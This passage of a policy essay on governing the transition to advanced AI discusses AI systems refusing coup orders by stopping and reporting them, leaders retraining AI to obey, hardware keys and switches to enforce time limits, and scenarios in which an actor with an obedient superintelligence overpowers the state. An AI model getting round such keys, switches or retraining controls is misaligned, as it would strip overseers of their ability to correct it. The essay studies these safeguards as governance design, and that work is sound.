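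An AI's refusal could replace some of the protection that human disobedience provides today. Suppose a president loses an election and orders a military AI to lock the new legislators out of their building. A suitably trained AI would refuse and alert the courts instead of obeying its commander. The founders of the project described above could limit the AI's goals so that it could not be loyal to one country or person.

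But the president might change the law and then claim the order was lawful. Training should therefore teach the AI to refuse particular acts, such as cancelling an election or ignoring a court's ruling, even if a new decree permits them. Some people will fear that an AI that can refuse its operators may do so for bad reasons. The safest form of refusal is to stop work, report the order and let people decide what happens next. An AI that arrested the president on its own initiative would be exercising the kind of power that the safeguard is supposed to limit.

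A determined leader could still try to retrain the system or replace it with one that always obeys. Retraining a large model takes computers, time and specialists, which makes the leader more likely to comply with the rules on refusal. If three separate groups had to approve any change to those rules, and outside inspectors could see large training runs, a leader would have to persuade or deceive many people. These safeguards work best before AI has replaced those people.

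### Time limits and duties to hand back power

Even well-protected emergency powers should end, and the examples of Sulla and Caesar suggest that outsiders need a way to enforce the time limit. The hardware that runs a pivotal AI could be built to need a new digital key every 90 days, which six of nine governments would have to supply.

The key might expire during a real emergency, or some governments might withhold it for unrelated reasons. The contract could let purely defensive functions, such as detecting a rogue AI, continue briefly while a court settled the dispute. All other uses would stop at once. Someone other than the leader should decide which functions are defensive.

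A developer with a duty to hand back authority also needs someone to hand it to. Soares would leave humanity's long-run choices to "some healthy process", but a developer can't transfer its computers to a process that doesn't exist yet. Intelsat's provisional agreement was more specific about who would take part in the new talks, what principles they had to follow and how to protect existing investors.

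Timing is harder for AGI than it was for Intelsat, which took more than eight years to replace its provisional rules, including just over two years of talks. Forethought's AGI project would allow up to five years after AGI arrives to replace its own, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. But Forethought expects advanced AI to compress a century of progress into a few years, so America could have entrenched its 52 per cent by the deadline. It would be better to start the talks before AGI and let the provisional rules expire within months of its arrival.

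Forethought also proposes a convention that takes effect when AI reaches agreed levels of ability. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties for what followed. Forethought thinks this may be feasible if countries can agree quickly enough, but doubts whether enforcement and the technical details would work. The Intelsat talks took two years, so governments could use the month to sign drafts they had already negotiated, but could hardly start from nothing.

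### What the transition should lead to

Time limits raise the question of what should replace the provisional arrangements. Friederich expects the operators of an obedient AGI to abuse their power eventually, and wants AGI to be a project of whole societies over several generations. Liberal democracies would develop systems that live in symbiosis with people and do not simply do what an operator wants.

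Friederich's approach is comparable to English law, which nobody alive designed as a whole and under which no prime minister can order a judge to imprison a rival. If it worked, it would spread control very widely. But it would be slow, and a rival could build an obedient superintelligence long before several generations had shaped a symbiotic one. He considers obedient AGI as a possible intermediate step, but that would bring back the problem of persuading its operators to give up power. Democratic governments could begin more modestly by banning AI that unconditionally obeys any single operator, a measure close to the safeguard against coups.

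In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill starts from what a society needs, regardless of whom the AI obeys. He introduces "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they choose a route. He would not commit to a particular utopia, because past designs for one often look horrifying to later generations. He also thinks solving one urgent problem at a time is inadequate, because the transition will bring many at once and people will need some way to choose between them.

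His provisional list includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, keeping many futures possible, and helping people reflect on their values. These are good tests for a hand-back plan. A developer that ended the danger but kept sole control of AI would fail them, because everyone else's options would depend on its permission. But the list does not specify who should govern in the meantime, and a dictator could claim to provide most of what is on it.

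Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), press that objection. They are legal and philosophical scholars who think that markets and democracy, suitably adapted, remain the best way to govern even the far future. MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a well-meaning group whose coup would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching the 50 per cent mark, while a democratic path would certainly reach 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but only it could produce a viatopia.

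This is a fair warning against pursuing the threshold regardless of the consequences, but it is less damaging to the idea itself. MacAskill does not recommend maximising the chance of reaching the threshold, and he allows that even a benevolent dictator may be unable to bring about a good outcome. Someone who used viatopia as a list of things to protect, and compared plans by their overall prospects, would choose the democratic path.

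Goldstein and Salib also criticise the "long reflection", an older proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity make itself safe and then think carefully before taking irreversible steps. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries. If people had to finish thinking before such changes occurred, somebody would have to prevent the growth. MacAskill now says the reflection might not take long, since superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking quickly. People would still need time to debate its conclusions.

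The positive case for liberal institutions is that they correct mistakes nobody foresaw. Marx predicted that industrial capitalism would concentrate wealth and impoverish workers, but democracies taxed the rich and built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib note that even Standard Oil lost its dominance. They expect democracies to respond similarly to AI, because if automation put most people out of work, most voters would want redistribution and governments would have to provide it.

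Critics answer that a government funded by taxes on AI would stop needing its citizens, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still need the owners to pay and voters to keep it in office. They think that even if one private company owned all the AI, voters could easily have it expropriated or heavily regulated.

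Bostrom's model would make that step as difficult as possible. His investors need protection from government seizure of the company, while Goldstein and Salib's voters need the power to seize it if its owners become too rich. The law can partly meet both needs by protecting shareholders from arbitrary confiscation while allowing ordinary taxes and antitrust cases. If a choice is unavoidable, democratic control should come first, because investors who lose their shares can still vote for compensation.

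Goldstein and Salib are right that new institutions need to do better than tested ones, and that critics often forget how well democracies have adapted. But their argument assumes that the state remains strong enough to enforce its laws on AI companies. Standard Oil could not have defeated the US Army, but a company with an obedient superintelligence might be able to, as might a government that had one and no longer intended to hold elections. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious route from AGI in a liberal democracy to one all-powerful institution, though a pivotal act by one actor would be such a route.

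They acknowledge that democracy would need to change if AIs became citizens, because AIs are easy to copy. They suggest limiting the total share of AI votes, or denying the vote to systems that merely follow their owners' wishes. The second rule seems necessary, since a billionaire could otherwise gain a million extra votes by running a million obedient copies.

Markets and elections are therefore the best default for the longer run, provided something else keeps a small group from taking control before then.

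### Comparing the mechanisms

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (very good) and are rough judgements. Enforceability means the chance that a leader would comply after winning.

| Mechanism | Benefit | Control | Enforceability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | 3: could pay everyone, but takes under a tenth of profit in the worked example | 1: recipients have no votes | 2: depends on courts and honest accounts | 4: each company can sign alone |
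| Open Global Investment | 2: gains follow wealth unless funds buy shares for the poor | 2: investors vote, but the rich hold most shares | 3: rests on tested property law and investors in many countries | 5: much of it already exists |
| Intelsat for AGI | 3: every country that keeps the rules gets a share, often a tiny one | 3: allies can block major decisions, but most countries cannot | 3: allies hold keys, switches and chip supplies | 2: needs a treaty and American consent |
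| Multi-sovereign deterrence | 3: promises computing by need, with few details | 4: a minority of members can stop a project | 3: many states hold switches, but using force risks war | 1: rivals must first pool their computers |
| Safeguards against coups | 1: distributes no income | 3: restrains insiders, but gives outsiders little say in ordinary decisions | 3: strong if in place early, weaker if leaders can retrain the AI secretly | 4: developers can start now |
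| Time limits and hand-back duties | 1: distributes no income | 3: returns power, but only at the end | 2: fails unless outsiders can cut the power off | 4: lawmakers can add them to any approval |
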